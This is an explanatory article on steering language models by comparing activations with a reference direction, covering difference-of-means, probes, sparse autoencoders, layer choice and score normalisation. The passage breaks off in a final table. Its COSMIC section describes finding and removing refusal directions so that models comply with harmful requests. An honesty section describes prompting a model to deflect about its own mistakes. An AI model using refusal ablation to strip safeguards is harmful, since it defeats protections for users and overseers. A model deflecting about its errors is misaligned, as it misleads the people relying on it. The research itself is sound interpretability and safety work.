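# Using the similarity between a language model's activations and a reference direction to control its behaviour

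## What activations, reference directions and similarity scores are

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. To make a prediction, it computes many intermediate numbers, and some patterns in those numbers vary with properties of the text, such as its topic or sentiment. One family of methods controls a model by changing these numbers. The researcher picks a direction that represents a behaviour, measures how closely the numbers align with it, and uses the result to decide whether to change them and by how much. The model's weights, the parameters learned in training, don't change.

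### From text to activations

A model first splits its input into tokens, which may be words, parts of words or single characters, and gives each one an ID number. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, gives the example of "cat" becoming token 1777. A lookup table then replaces that number with a vector, a list of numbers such as [0.41, …, 0.97]. After this, the model works only with vectors, one per token.

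These vectors pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the usual design for language models, each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, so that the vector for "bank" can come out differently after "river" than after "savings". The other part, a small network called an MLP, works on each token's vector separately. Both parts add their output to the vector that came in; neither replaces it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. At any depth it is simply a sum:

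residual stream after layer ℓ = token's starting vector + everything that layers 1 to ℓ have added

After the last layer, the model turns the final token's vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It then picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

An activation, written h, is the value of this running vector for one token at one layer. A prompt of 20 tokens in a model with 30 layers has 600 activations. Each activation contains 1,600 numbers in GPT-2-XL, a 2019 model that many of the early experiments used, and tens of thousands in large models.

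Elhage and colleagues point out that whatever a layer adds to the stream stays there unless a later layer removes it, so a change at a middle layer can affect every later layer. They also point out that the individual entries of the vector have no special status, because one could rotate the whole space, rotate the matrices that use it to match, and get the same model behaviour. A single entry therefore need not mean anything by itself, and it makes more sense to look for meaning in directions, each of which can mix many entries.

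### The hypothesis that concepts are directions

The idea of such directions predates today's language models. In the early 2010s, researchers found that taking the word vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gives a vector near "queen", as if the same step led from male to female for any word. Under the linear representation hypothesis, which extends this idea to the activations of language models, concepts correspond to directions, and a concept's strength is given by how far an activation lies along its direction. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted two new papers using the phrase in 2022 and 447 in 2025.

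The idea that concepts are directions remains a hypothesis. Its strong version, that *all* concepts are directions, is almost certainly false: GPT-2-small and Mistral 7B represent days of the week on a circle, and several models represent numbers along a spiral. The weak version, that *some* concepts are directions, has plenty of support. But Lee and colleagues point out that it is nearly impossible to refute, since any concept that fails the test can be counted as one of the exceptions. They want each claim to be about a particular model, layer, concept and dataset. An experiment they describe shows why. Researchers took a network trained on records of the board game Othello and tried to read the board from its activations with a linear classifier. The classifier was 62 to 75 per cent accurate at telling black stones from white, but reached 99 per cent when the researchers changed only the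 definition of the concept, labelling the stones "mine" and "yours" instead.

The most recent evidence is favourable but qualified. In *How to track your tangent space*, Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues (2026) split the activations of three open models (3 to 7 billion parameters) into a roughly linear part and a curved remainder. Most of the interpretable content seemed to lie in the linear part, except in some tasks with known curved structure. However, they measured interpretability with a tool that converts activations into likely output words, and they also show that one can erase concepts from this tool's readout without changing what the model writes.

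A model presumably deals with far more concepts than its activations have entries. Only as many directions as there are entries can be exactly perpendicular, but many more can fit if they overlap slightly. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the number of concepts a layer can hold, with each still linearly readable, may grow exponentially with the number of neurons. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) warns that a direction estimated from a limited set of examples may pick up other factors that happened to occur alongside the intended one. Braun cites a case in which pushing a model towards positive sentiment also made it refuse fewer harmful requests.

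A direction's meaning may also change. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found a direction in Google's Gemma 3 that cleanly separated true answers from false ones. After a short exchange establishing that it was "opposite day", the false answers scored as more factual than the true ones.

### Projection, norm and cosine score

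Suppose one has a direction for some behaviour, typically from comparing average activations on texts that show the behaviour and texts that do not. Scaled to length one, it is the reference direction, v. Comparing an activation with it takes three quantities:

- The **projection** is the dot product h · v: multiply matching entries and add up the results. It says how far h extends along v.
- The **norm** ‖h‖ is the length of h, the square root of the sum of its squared entries.
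- The **cosine score** is the projection divided by the norm. It runs from −1 (opposite directions) through 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (same direction).

Take a toy activation with three entries, h = (3, 4, 0), and v = (1, 0, 0). The projection is 3, the norm is √(9 + 16) = 5, and the cosine score is 3/5 = 0.6. Here is what happens to the three numbers when h changes:

| Activation | Projection | Norm | Cosine score |
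|---|---|---|---|
| h = (3, 4, 0) | 3 | 5 | 0.6 |
| 2h = (6, 8, 0) | 6 | 10 | 0.6 |
| h + 2v = (5, 4, 0) | 5 | 6.4 | 0.78 |
| h + 50v = (53, 4, 0) | 53 | 53.2 | 0.997 |

Doubling h doubles its projection onto v but does not change the cosine score, which depends only on the angle between them. Adding 2v raises the projection by 2, but it also lengthens the activation and turns it towards v. In general, adding αv changes the projection from p to p + α and the norm from ‖h‖ to √(‖h‖² + 2αp + α²). As α increases, the projection rises without limit while the cosine score levels off near 1, by which point almost nothing in the activation's direction comes from the original text.

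The choice between cosine similarity and the projection depends on whether an activation's length carries information. Transformers rescale activations before most layers use them, which is an argument for cosine similarity. But under the linear representation hypothesis, the distance along v is the strength of the concept, which favours the projection. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) points out that each measure carries assumptions that papers rarely state. Rotating the space or rescaling it uniformly doesn't change a cosine score, but adding the same constant vector to every activation does, so the score also depends on the choice of origin.

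### Reading a property and changing it

A direction can be used for probing or steering. Probing uses a simple classifier, usually linear, to estimate from an activation whether some property is present. Steering changes the activation while the model runs, to try to change the output.

A direction that detects a concept well may not be good for controlling it. A probe may find information about sentiment in the activations, for example, even though the later layers don't use it. Lee and colleagues therefore distinguish whether a concept is linearly decodable from whether the model's computation relies on it, which only an intervention can settle. Yao and colleagues add that a probe's weights and a steering vector are different kinds of mathematical object, even though both are lists of numbers of the same length. If we multiply the first entry of every activation by ten, we must also multiply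 the steering vector's first entry by ten to have the same effect, but divide the probe's first weight by ten to get the same reading. Using a probe's weights as a steering vector therefore assumes a particular way of measuring lengths and angles.

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) gave the best-known early demonstration of steering, called activation addition, in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*. They ran the model on "Love" and on "Hate", recorded the activations at one chosen layer, and subtracted the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations. They multiplied the difference by the steering strength (α in the formulas above). Then they ran the model on an ordinary prompt and added the scaled difference to the activations of its first few tokens at the same layer. Given "I hate you because", the unmodified model continued with an insult, while the steered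 model wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". The procedure needs no training and only a few runs of the model.

Single examples like this prove little, and Turner and colleagues say that they tried various prompt pairs and displayed the most compelling of three completions. Their counts are better evidence. Adding a "weddings" vector at the best layer of GPT-2-XL raised the share of completions containing wedding-related words from about 2 per cent to over 90 per cent. With a love-minus-hate vector, Llama-3-8B continued 67 per cent of negative film reviews positively, up from 42 per cent. However, the text also became less fluent, as a measure of disfluency rose from 6.1 to 15.2.

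They also tested whether adding any vector of the same length would change the text in the same way. A random vector as long as the "Anger" minus "Calm" vector had little visible effect, which suggests that the vector's direction matters. To test whether the method merely acts like an extra word in the prompt, they took the starting vectors for "Anger" and "Calm", before any layer had processed them, and added their difference at layer 20. The completions barely became angrier, so the useful direction seems to come largely from what the layers compute.

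Some interventions failed. Adding "Love" without subtracting "Hate" had almost no effect. The wedding vector at a strength of 100 produced broken sentences. A vector meant to make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome worked on GPT-2-XL but failed on Llama-13B. The successful interventions made large changes to the activations. At its working strength of 10, the anger vector was nearly ten times as long as the activations it was added to, and Turner and colleagues estimate that it determined about 90 per cent of the result. The bottom row of the table above has the same proportions.

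### What the score is for

Activation addition adds the same vector whether the activation already points strongly towards the target or directly away from it, because it never computes a similarity score. A method that first measures the similarity between h and v can use the score in three ways.

One use of the score is to predict behaviour. The researcher computes the score without changing anything in the model, perhaps before the model starts its answer, and checks whether high scores go with the behaviour. This can work even if the direction plays no part in causing the behaviour, as long as high scores and the behaviour reliably occur together.

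The score can also be used as a gate, a rule that switches an intervention on. With a threshold of 2 on the projection, the toy activation (3, 4, 0) would trigger steering and (1, 4, 0) would not. The score must be accurate on individual cases, not just on average, because a wrong score can trigger steering on a harmless question. The steering vector must also work once switched on, and it may differ from the vector used to compute the score.

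The most demanding use is to move the score to a chosen value. To bring the projection to a target t, one adds αv with

α = t − h · v

so that each activation gets its own steering strength. For a target of 5, the activation (3, 4, 0) needs α = 2 and (1, 4, 0) needs α = 4, while one that already stands at 6 needs α = −1. The arithmetic always comes out. Whether the behaviour follows is an empirical matter, because setting a score is only useful if the later layers respond to the direction in the way the researcher assumed.

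All three uses need access to the model's internals. Computing a score requires reading activations at a chosen layer, and steering requires writing altered values back before the computation continues. Turner and colleagues noted that commercial interfaces, which accept a prompt and return text, generally do not expose these activations. Much of the research therefore uses models with published weights, such as GPT-2, Llama and Gemma, which anyone with suitable hardware can run and modify. For a closed model, only the developer, or someone they give access to, can compute the score.

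## Building a reference direction and choosing its layer

To build a reference direction, researchers write contrasting examples, run the model on them and record its activations at chosen tokens. They then compute a direction at each layer, choose a layer, and check the result on held-out examples. Most of these steps can be done in several ways, which can give different directions.

### Writing examples and choosing tokens

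Contrasting examples are two sets of texts that differ in the behaviour of interest and as little as possible in anything else. A simple way to get them is to give the same question two answers. Braun used 36 sets of multiple-choice questions, each about one trait or attitude of an AI assistant. A question about short-sightedness offers 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after a week. The model reads it once with the short-sighted answer filled in and once with the patient one, so the two texts differ by a single letter. (The letter has to vary from question to question, or the direction may come to stand for "B" instead of short-sightedness.)

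In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) had the model write its own examples to get a direction for honesty in ordinary prose. In each of 50 scenarios, the model has made a mistake, such as missing a security hole in a code review, and the affected user asks about it. The model answers under two sets of instructions that differ only in the last line, which tells it either to report truthfully or to deflect.

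To test how many pairs are enough, Braun computed a direction from 500 pairs for each question set, then recomputed it from random subsets. For most sets, the direction from 100 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with the 500-pair direction, and 150 pairs raised this above 0.95. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025), a short paper on the same experiments, reports that directions computed from 5 to 30 examples vary too much for a fair comparison between prompt formats.

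The researcher must also decide which tokens' activations to use. Braun used the answer letter, where the two texts diverge. Herbster and colleagues averaged over the whole response. *COSMIC* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025), which studied refusal, used the last few tokens of the prompt. These are formatting markers between the user's request and the model's answer, and they carry little content.

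The prompt format and the choice of token can greatly change the direction. Braun compared seven formats, some with the answer filled in and others with an instruction or five worked examples before the question. The cosine similarity between directions for the same behaviour ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. But no format steered clearly better than the rest, so quite different directions can have similar effects.

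### Three ways to compute the direction

The **difference of means** is the simplest. If μ⁺ is the average activation on examples that show the behaviour and μ⁻ the average on those that don't, then

v = (μ⁺ − μ⁻) / ‖μ⁺ − μ⁻‖

The difference of means, μ⁺ − μ⁻, requires no tuning. It also suits steering, because adding it unscaled to every negative activation moves their average exactly onto the positive average. Its weakness is that it ignores how widely the activations scatter around those averages.

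The **first principal component** is the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. *EasySteer* (2025), which presents a software framework for steering, describes a version for paired examples: take the midpoint of each pair and subtract it from both members. If c₁, c₂, … are the centred activations, then

v = the unit vector u that maximises (u · c₁)² + (u · c₂)² + …

This method finds the most prominent difference within the pairs. It does not need labels for which member of a pair is positive, so the sign of the resulting direction v is arbitrary, and v and −v fit equally well. EasySteer flips v if the positive group's average projection onto it is lower than the negative group's. A bigger problem is that the most prominent difference may be unrelated to the behaviour.

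A **logistic-regression probe** learns to tell the two groups apart. It estimates the probability that an activation comes from the positive group as

P(positive) = σ(w · h + b), and v = w / ‖w‖

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and training adjusts the weights w and the offset b to fit the labels. Unlike the difference of means, the probe can take the scatter into account and turn away from noisy directions. It also supplies a threshold for free: the estimated probability is one half where the projection onto v equals −b/‖w‖, and a gate can use that value. Steering with its weights does, however, carry the assumption about lengths and angles that Yao and colleagues point out.

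*Steering Awareness* (2025) lists about ten other ways to build a reference direction, including geometric medians and support vector machines, along with a random direction of matching length as a control.

Herbster and colleagues measured how far the first and third methods agree, averaging the cosine between the two directions over all layers of each model:

| Model | Behaviour | Mean cosine |
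|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Compassion | 0.99 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Compassion | 0.98 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Honesty | 0.94 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Honesty | 0.80 |

Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would have a cosine near 0, so even 0.80 is substantial agreement, though it still means an angle of about 37 degrees. Herbster and colleagues attribute the exception to overlap between honest and dishonest activations, which were harder to separate in Qwen. The probe's direction differed from the line between the averages because this classified more activations correctly. They suggest that the probe may be the better choice in such cases. That is plausible for classification, but the cosine between two directions doesn't show which one steers better.

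### Directions from sparse autoencoders

The methods above start from a behaviour and look for its direction. A sparse autoencoder starts from the activations themselves. It is a small network trained to rebuild each activation from a few directions in a large dictionary:

z = ReLU(Wₑh + bₑ), ĥ = W_d z + b_d

The encoder (the first formula) turns h into a much longer list z, with ReLU setting negative entries to zero. The decoder then reconstructs h from z as ĥ. Training rewards accurate reconstructions and penalises non-zero entries in z. Each column of the decoder matrix W_d is a direction, often called a feature, and the matching entry of z gives its strength. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) explains why steering uses the decoder's directions rather than the encoder's. The encoder only has to detect a feature, so its weights may include anything that helps distinguish that feature from others,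 while the decoder's directions have to rebuild the activation.

Contrasting examples are still useful for choosing a feature. Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, ran Google's Gemma 2 models on prompts with and without an instruction (or, for mathematics, worked examples). Xie recorded the strongest features at the final token of each prompt and discarded those common to both versions. The table compares the best single feature with the difference of means by percentage of correct responses. GSM8K and SVAMP are sets of mathematical word problems.

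| Task | Difference of means | Best single feature | Wording in the prompt instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSON format | 97.6 | 43.9 | 67.1 (the word "JSON") |
| All lower case | 95.6 | 92.2 | 80.0 (an instruction) |
| All upper case | 65.5 | 81.6 | 70.1 (an instruction) |
| GSM8K, 2B model | 13.0 | 18.9 | 18.4 ("Since") |
| GSM8K, 9B model | 58.7 | 52.2 | 58.2 ("First") |
| SVAMP, 9B model | 56.0 | 70.8 | 68.3 ("to") |

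Neither method is better on every test. Xie concludes that sparse autoencoders do better on mathematics, which is true of most of the tests but not of GSM8K on the larger model. On SVAMP, the difference of means lowered the score below the unsteered model's 64.7. The mathematics results are also less impressive compared with the last column. The difference of means made the 9B model begin its answers with "First", and typing "First" worked about as well.

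The features' published descriptions were a poor guide. The feature that best produced upper-case text is described as representing rules and conditions in user agreements. Xie found no usable feature for making the model include a particular word, because nearly the same features were active with and without the instruction.

Using one feature at a time may also make steering with sparse autoencoders look less effective than it is. Xie found three features related to JSON but did not combine them. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that choosing features by statistics alone is not the best strategy, and that combining features with similar directions steers better. *Steering LLMs?* also argues that sparse autoencoders can beat simple baselines. For a behaviour with good contrasting examples, though, the difference of means is much less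 work because it doesn't require training an autoencoder or finding one already trained for that model and layer.

### Choosing the layer

The direct way to choose a layer is to steer at each one and grade the results. Herbster and colleagues did this for all 80 layers of Llama and 64 of Qwen. A judge model scored the answers, and they kept the setting that most improved the behaviour while coherence stayed at or above 90 per cent of its normal level. For Llama, they chose layer 26 for honesty and layer 29 for compassion in most settings. Steering worked poorly at very early and very late layers, so a search on a new model can concentrate on the middle. Many researchers skip the search, including Braun, who took layer 13 of 32 from earlier work, and Xie, who used a layer about four-fifths of the way up.

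Grading needs a reliable judge or a rule. For refusals, a common rule is to look for typical opening words such as "I", but this counts "I can do that!" as a refusal and misses "Here's why I cannot help". Siu and colleagues designed COSMIC to choose both token and layer without looking at the text. It works as follows:

1. Compute the difference of means between 180 harmful and 180 harmless requests, at every layer and at each of the last five prompt tokens. A model with 32 layers gives 160 candidates.
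2. At each layer, compute the cosine between the activations on harmful requests and those on harmless ones. Keep the tenth of the layers where it is lowest; these are the layers for measuring.
3. Take 100 new requests of each kind. For each candidate, add it to the activations on the harmless requests, which should induce refusal. On the harmful requests, remove it by replacing h with h − (h · v)v, which should suppress refusal.
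4. Record the activations for the first output token at the measuring layers and average them over requests. Compute two cosines: steered harmless against normal harmful, and steered harmful against normal harmless.
5. Choose the candidate with the highest sum of the two cosines.

A good direction makes the model's activations on harmless requests resemble those on harmful ones, and vice versa. Before the last step, COSMIC discards candidates from the final fifth of the layers and those that change the model's output probabilities too much on harmless requests. Siu and colleagues describe the method as entirely independent of outputs, which is a slight overstatement because the second filter uses output probabilities. However, the method doesn't require anyone to read the model's answers or know what a refusal looks like.

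On eight models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, COSMIC's directions were generally competitive with those from the word-matching rule, though sometimes worse. The two methods often made nearly the same choice. For Llama-3.1-70B, for example, both picked the fifth-to-last token at layer 25. Both methods failed on Gemma-2-27B. Word matching found no acceptable direction, and COSMIC picked one from layer 0, but removing it did not make the model comply with any harmful test requests.

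A harder test used a prompt that ordered the model to refuse everything, which makes word matching useless because every answer is a refusal. Siu and colleagues first added the prompt only to the requests used for scoring candidates. Across six models and two steering formulas, COSMIC chose the same token and layer as before in 10 of 12 cases, so the model's activations still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. When they also added the prompt to the requests used to compute the candidates, the results became erratic. With the chosen direction removed, Qwen2.5-72B complied with 17 per cent of harmful requests, down from 89 per cent, while Llama-3.1-8B complied with 84 per cent, up from 63 per cent. COSMIC can only choose among the candidates it has, and those depend on the contrast between the harmful and harmless examples.

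High similarity can also be misleading. Candidates from the last prompt token at late layers sometimes scored very well, apparently because they are right next to the first output token and alter its activation without affecting the decision to refuse. Siu and colleagues added a filter that drops last-token candidates from layers beyond those where the other four tokens peak. The filter addresses the one failure they noticed, but there may be others, so it would be unwise to rely on a direction chosen this way without testing some outputs.

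### Predicting whether a direction will steer reliably

Braun built each direction from 250 pairs and tested it on 500 other questions, measuring how far steering shifted the model's preference towards the answer that matches the behaviour. The average shift was towards that answer, but steering had the opposite effect on about a third of the questions, ranging from 3 to 50 per cent depending on the behaviour. Two properties of the training activations predicted which behaviours could be steered well.

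Each pair of examples has its own difference vector, and the difference of means, v, is the average of these vectors. The cosine between each vector and v measures how closely the individual differences agree with their average. If two pairs give (1, 0.2) and (1, −0.2), then v is (1, 0), and each difference has a cosine of 1/√1.04 ≈ 0.98 with it. If the pairs instead give (1, 2) and (1, −2), v is still (1, 0), but each cosine is only 1/√5 ≈ 0.45. You can't tell from v alone that most of each difference in the second case is perpendicular to it. The first principal component in that case is (0, 1), which is itself perpendicular to v, because the squared entries add up to 2 along the first axis and 8 along the second.

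Real cosines are lower than in this toy example because activations have thousands of entries in which to differ. In Braun's most steerable sets, the individual differences were typically about twice as long as their mean, which corresponds to a cosine of roughly 0.5. In the least steerable sets, they were more than four times as long, so the cosine was below about 0.25. A cosine of 0.45 would therefore be a good result.

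The other predictor is how well the two groups separate along the direction. Project every activation onto v, and let m⁺ and m⁻ be the average projections of the two groups and s⁺ and s⁻ their standard deviations. The separation index is

d′ = |m⁺ − m⁻| / √((s⁺² + s⁻²)/2)

If the averages are 4 apart and both standard deviations are 1, d′ is 4 and the groups barely overlap. If both standard deviations are 4 instead, d′ is 1 and the groups overlap heavily. In Braun's tests, higher d′ and higher agreement were each associated with larger steering effects and fewer questions on which steering backfired.

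The result of this check depends on the direction used. Along the probe's direction, even the least steerable sets showed almost no overlap. But Braun trained the probe on the same 1,000 activations, each with 4,096 entries. With so many more entries than examples, a linear classifier can fit almost any labelling, even a random one, so separation along a probe's direction is informative only on held-out examples.

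Braun's results come from one model, Llama 2 7B. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* extends them to six newer models and 38 datasets. Its best predictor of steerability is a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared length of the difference of means divided by the total variance within the two groups. This ratio's correlation with steerability was between 0.69 and 0.82, depending on the model. Agreement predicted steerability nearly as well, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.82. The relationship held after controlling for the layer or the dataset. To find out why, the study simulated activations with a known true direction, and the ratio had a correlation of 0.91 with how closely the difference of means matched that direction. A low ratio can therefore mean that the examples didn't recover the behaviour's direction, or that the behaviour has no single direction.

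All of these tests used multiple-choice questions, and correlations don't show that improving a predictor will improve steering. One of Braun's results suggests it may not. Putting an instruction before each question raised agreement so much that, for most behaviours, 10 pairs gave nearly the same direction as 500, but steering was no more reliable. Presumably the instructions added much the same component to every difference, which made the differences more alike without making the behaviour easier to control. Agreement scores are therefore best compared between directions built with the same prompt format. Braun takes the similar results across formats as a sign that steering is unreliable mainly because of how the model represents a behaviour, in which case better examples will not fix the problem.

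## Measuring how closely an activation matches the direction

Once the direction and layer are fixed, computing a score takes one dot product and possibly a division by the norm. The result depends on whether that division is done, what is subtracted from the activation first, which tokens are used, and which other scores it is compared with.

### Whether to divide by the norm

The projection equals the cosine score times the norm, so the two measures can rank activations differently only if norms vary. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) measured that variation in seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 70 billion parameters in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*. They ran ten collections of text, from news articles to code, through each model and recorded norms three-quarters of the way up the layers. The table shows the standard deviation of the norm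 as a percentage of its mean for five of the models.

| Model | Last prompt token | All prompt tokens | Generated tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 7.2 | 478.8 | 11.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8.0 | 140.0 | 12.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 8.8 | 149.6 | 15.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (base model) | 8.8 | 126.1 | 89.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 52.7 | 99.6 | 21.1 |

At the last prompt token of a Llama or Qwen model, the choice between cosine similarity and projection makes little difference because activation norms vary little, with a standard deviation of 8 per cent of the average. If the cosine score is 0.10 and the average norm is 100, a norm one standard deviation below or above average gives a projection of 9.2 or 10.8. In Gemma, the same calculation gives 4.7 or 15.3, so a threshold on the projection would partly select for activations with large norms. Gemma's variation also depends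 on the kind of text, ranging from 17 per cent on biomedical questions to 88 per cent on scientific papers. Aparin and Gaintseva suspect that the variation comes from Gemma's architecture, which rescales the output of attention and of the MLP before adding it to the residual stream.

The very large figures for all prompt tokens come mostly from the start of the prompt. In Llama and Qwen, the first token is an attention sink, meaning that later tokens direct much of their attention to it whatever its content, and its activation can have a far larger norm than the others. The first token can therefore dominate an average over the prompt, so it is worth checking for this and usually leaving that token out.

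Even where norms vary, they may carry no information about the behaviour. To test this, Aparin and Gaintseva trained three probes for each model on each of four datasets, one on truthfulness, one on toxicity and two on sentiment. The first probe used the raw activation h, the second used the normalised activation h/‖h‖, and the third used only the norm ‖h‖. Normalising changed the accuracy by less than one percentage point in all 28 combinations of model and dataset. On one sentiment dataset, for example, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 92.5 per cent with raw activations and 92.4 per cent with normalised ones. Probes that used only the norm scored between 45 and 58 per cent, close to guessing.

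For these concepts, then, the cosine score loses almost no information. The Llama and Qwen results are weaker evidence of this than they look, because norms that barely vary can carry little information in the first place. Gemma is a better test, and its normalised probe also matched the raw one, although both were mediocre (58 to 75 per cent). The strength of some other concept might still show in the norm.

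The cosine score is therefore a sensible default for measuring a behaviour, especially in a model like Gemma. The projection is easier to set to a chosen value, because adding αv raises it by exactly α. The activation's norm does matter when steering. Aparin and Gaintseva found that holding it fixed under strong steering made the text much less fluent.

*Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* takes a slightly different route. This 2026 study includes a probe that never computes v and instead compares the activation with the average of each group:

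score = cos(h, μ⁺) − cos(h, μ⁻)

If μ⁺ and μ⁻ have the same length, this score equals a constant times the cosine score along the difference of means, so it ranks activations identically. If their lengths differ, the two scores can rank activations differently.

### Subtracting the average activation

Let v = (0, 1), and let two activations be (10, 1) and (10, −1). Their components along v have opposite signs, but their cosine scores are only about 0.1 and −0.1, because the first entry, which is the same in both, makes up nearly all of each norm. Subtracting their mean, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), with cosine scores of 1 and −1.

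This step is called centring. If m is the average activation over some reference texts, the centred cosine score is

(h − m) · v / ‖h − m‖

Centring subtracts the same amount, m · v, from every projection, so it never changes their order. It can change both the order and the signs of cosine scores. The activations (10, 6) and (10, 4) have cosine scores of 0.51 and 0.37, so both look well aligned with v, but after centring their scores are 1 and −1.

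Real activations have a large shared offset of this kind. Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, studied three models that produce both text and images. They took random pairs of text tokens from the middle layers and averaged the cosine between their activations:

| Model | Raw | After rescaling to length one and centring |
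|---|---|---|
| UniAR | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| Emu3.5 | 0.36 | 0.15 |
| Liquid | 0.51 | 0.09 |

They rescaled the activations first because text activations in Emu3.5 are about 19 times as long as image activations and would otherwise have dominated the average. They then subtracted the midpoint between the text average and the image average. All the text activations still lie to one side of that midpoint, which probably explains some of the remaining similarity.

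An earlier experiment shows that the offset can hide what a direction represents. Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, averaged GPT-2-XL's activations over fantasy, science-fiction and sports stories, then found the vocabulary words that best matched each average. All three genres gave the same five words, including "unthinkable", "enormous" and "massive". After the researchers subtracted the average activation on general text, the lists included "enchanted" for fantasy, "interstellar" for science fiction and "victorious" for sports.

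A difference of means doesn't need centring because, as Zeng and colleagues point out, any constant offset is in both averages and cancels. The activation being scored still contains its offset, so centring can matter for the score even when v doesn't need it.

Centring does not always improve steering. Jorgensen and colleagues also built vectors meant to trigger simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital. Centring raised average accuracy at one layer of GPT-J from 29.2 to 45.7 per cent, but it did not help at every layer. The size of the offset did not seem to predict which layers would benefit.

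### Entries with extreme values

Subtracting the mean removes what all activations share, but it does not remove the large variation from token to token that many models have in a few activation entries.

Cosine similarity is a sum with one term per entry, so each entry's contribution can be calculated. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, did this for random pairs of tokens in four early transformers. In two late layers of XLNet, a single entry out of 768 supplied at least 99 per cent of the average similarity. In XLNet's final layer, one entry averaged 180 while the others averaged about −0.08. When they deleted one entry from a late layer of BERT, the new similarities between tokens explained less than 5 per cent of the variance in the old ones. They also set individual entries to zero and measured the change in the models' predictions, and found that the entries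 that dominated cosine similarity did not dominate behaviour. *Outliers Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers Are Driven by Frequency* (2022) links such entries in BERT and RoBERTa to how often a token appears in the training text.

Newer models have the same problem. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that 70 to 99.9 per cent of the variance in middle-layer activations lies along a single direction. They trace this to enormous values that early layers write into a few entries at a few tokens to create attention sinks. Leaving out the first token cuts that direction's share from 97 per cent to 3 in Llama-3.1-8B, but the share is still 99.7 per cent in Qwen-2.5-7B, so this remedy has to be checked for each model.

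An extreme entry in the activation h can distort a score in two ways. If the corresponding entry in the direction v is small, the extreme entry increases the norm of h and pushes the cosine score towards zero. If the corresponding entry in v is also large, the score depends mostly on that one entry.

*"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, a 2026 study of negation, documents such an entry in v. The study computed separate directions from English, Vietnamese, French and Chinese sentences and compared them using cosine similarity. In Gemma-3-4B and Gemma-3-12B, one entry was over 2,000 times as large as the median entry and accounted for 84 to 93 per cent of each direction's squared length. This entry made the models' representations of negation look almost identical across the four languages, with an average cosine of about 0.96. Setting it to zero lowered the averages to 0.64 and 0.67, close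 to those for Qwen and Llama, which have no comparable entry. In the smallest Gemma model, the entry had the opposite effect, and setting it to zero raised the average from 0.54 to 0.64.

Removing the entry made almost no difference to steering. Adding or removing the direction still flipped translations between affirmative and negative about as often, with the rate changing by less than one percentage point on average and by four at most. The similarity of 0.96 was therefore largely an artefact of the measurement, and one can correct a score without correcting the steering vector.

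Zeroing works when one entry is to blame and is easy to spot. Timkey and van Schijndel recommend standardising every entry instead:

hᵢ′ = (hᵢ − mᵢ) / sᵢ

where mᵢ and sᵢ are the mean and standard deviation of entry i over a sample of text. After this, similarities between words matched human judgements better. One must then recompute v from standardised activations too, since the old v belongs to the old scale. Standardising also makes an assumption of its own, namely that a difference of one standard deviation counts equally in every entry.

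Another remedy is to remove the few directions along which activations vary most. The evidence for this is mixed in work on text embeddings, which represent a whole passage as one vector. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) removed dominant dimensions from nineteen embedding models and found that they account for the gap between cosine similarity and measures based on rank order. But *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) found that the unwanted effect can shift to other directions. In one model, the leading directions after centring still carried most of the average similarity between comments, and that similarity still tracked the comments' length (correlations of 0.83 and 0.84). If length is the problem, controlling for it is more reliable than deleting directions, which may not remove its effect.

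### Which tokens to read

A 300-token response has 300 scores at each layer, one per token. The choice of token determines what the score can reflect and how early it is available.

The activation at the **last prompt token** can be scored before the model has written anything, and attention lets it draw on the entire prompt. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), for example, takes both its probe and its steering direction from the point where generation begins. A score from this position can inform the decision whether to steer the answer at all, but it cannot reflect what happens later, such as a randomly sampled word that changes the rest of the answer.

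Scores on **generated tokens** track the answer as the model writes it, with a one-token delay. The model computes a token's activation when it reads that token back in to predict the next one. A high score at token 40 can therefore trigger a change to token 41, but not to token 40, which has already been written.

The **response average** isn't complete until the model finishes its answer, so it suits comparing finished responses or describing a response as a whole. *Many Are My Names* (2026) averages over response tokens to capture how a model's usual assistant persona differs from other personas across the whole generation.

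An average is only one way to pool many scores into one. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) also lists the maximum, the last token's score and the highest average over any window of consecutive tokens. Here is what these do to three invented responses of six tokens each:

| Scores by token | Mean | Maximum | Last token | Highest two-token average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
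| 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
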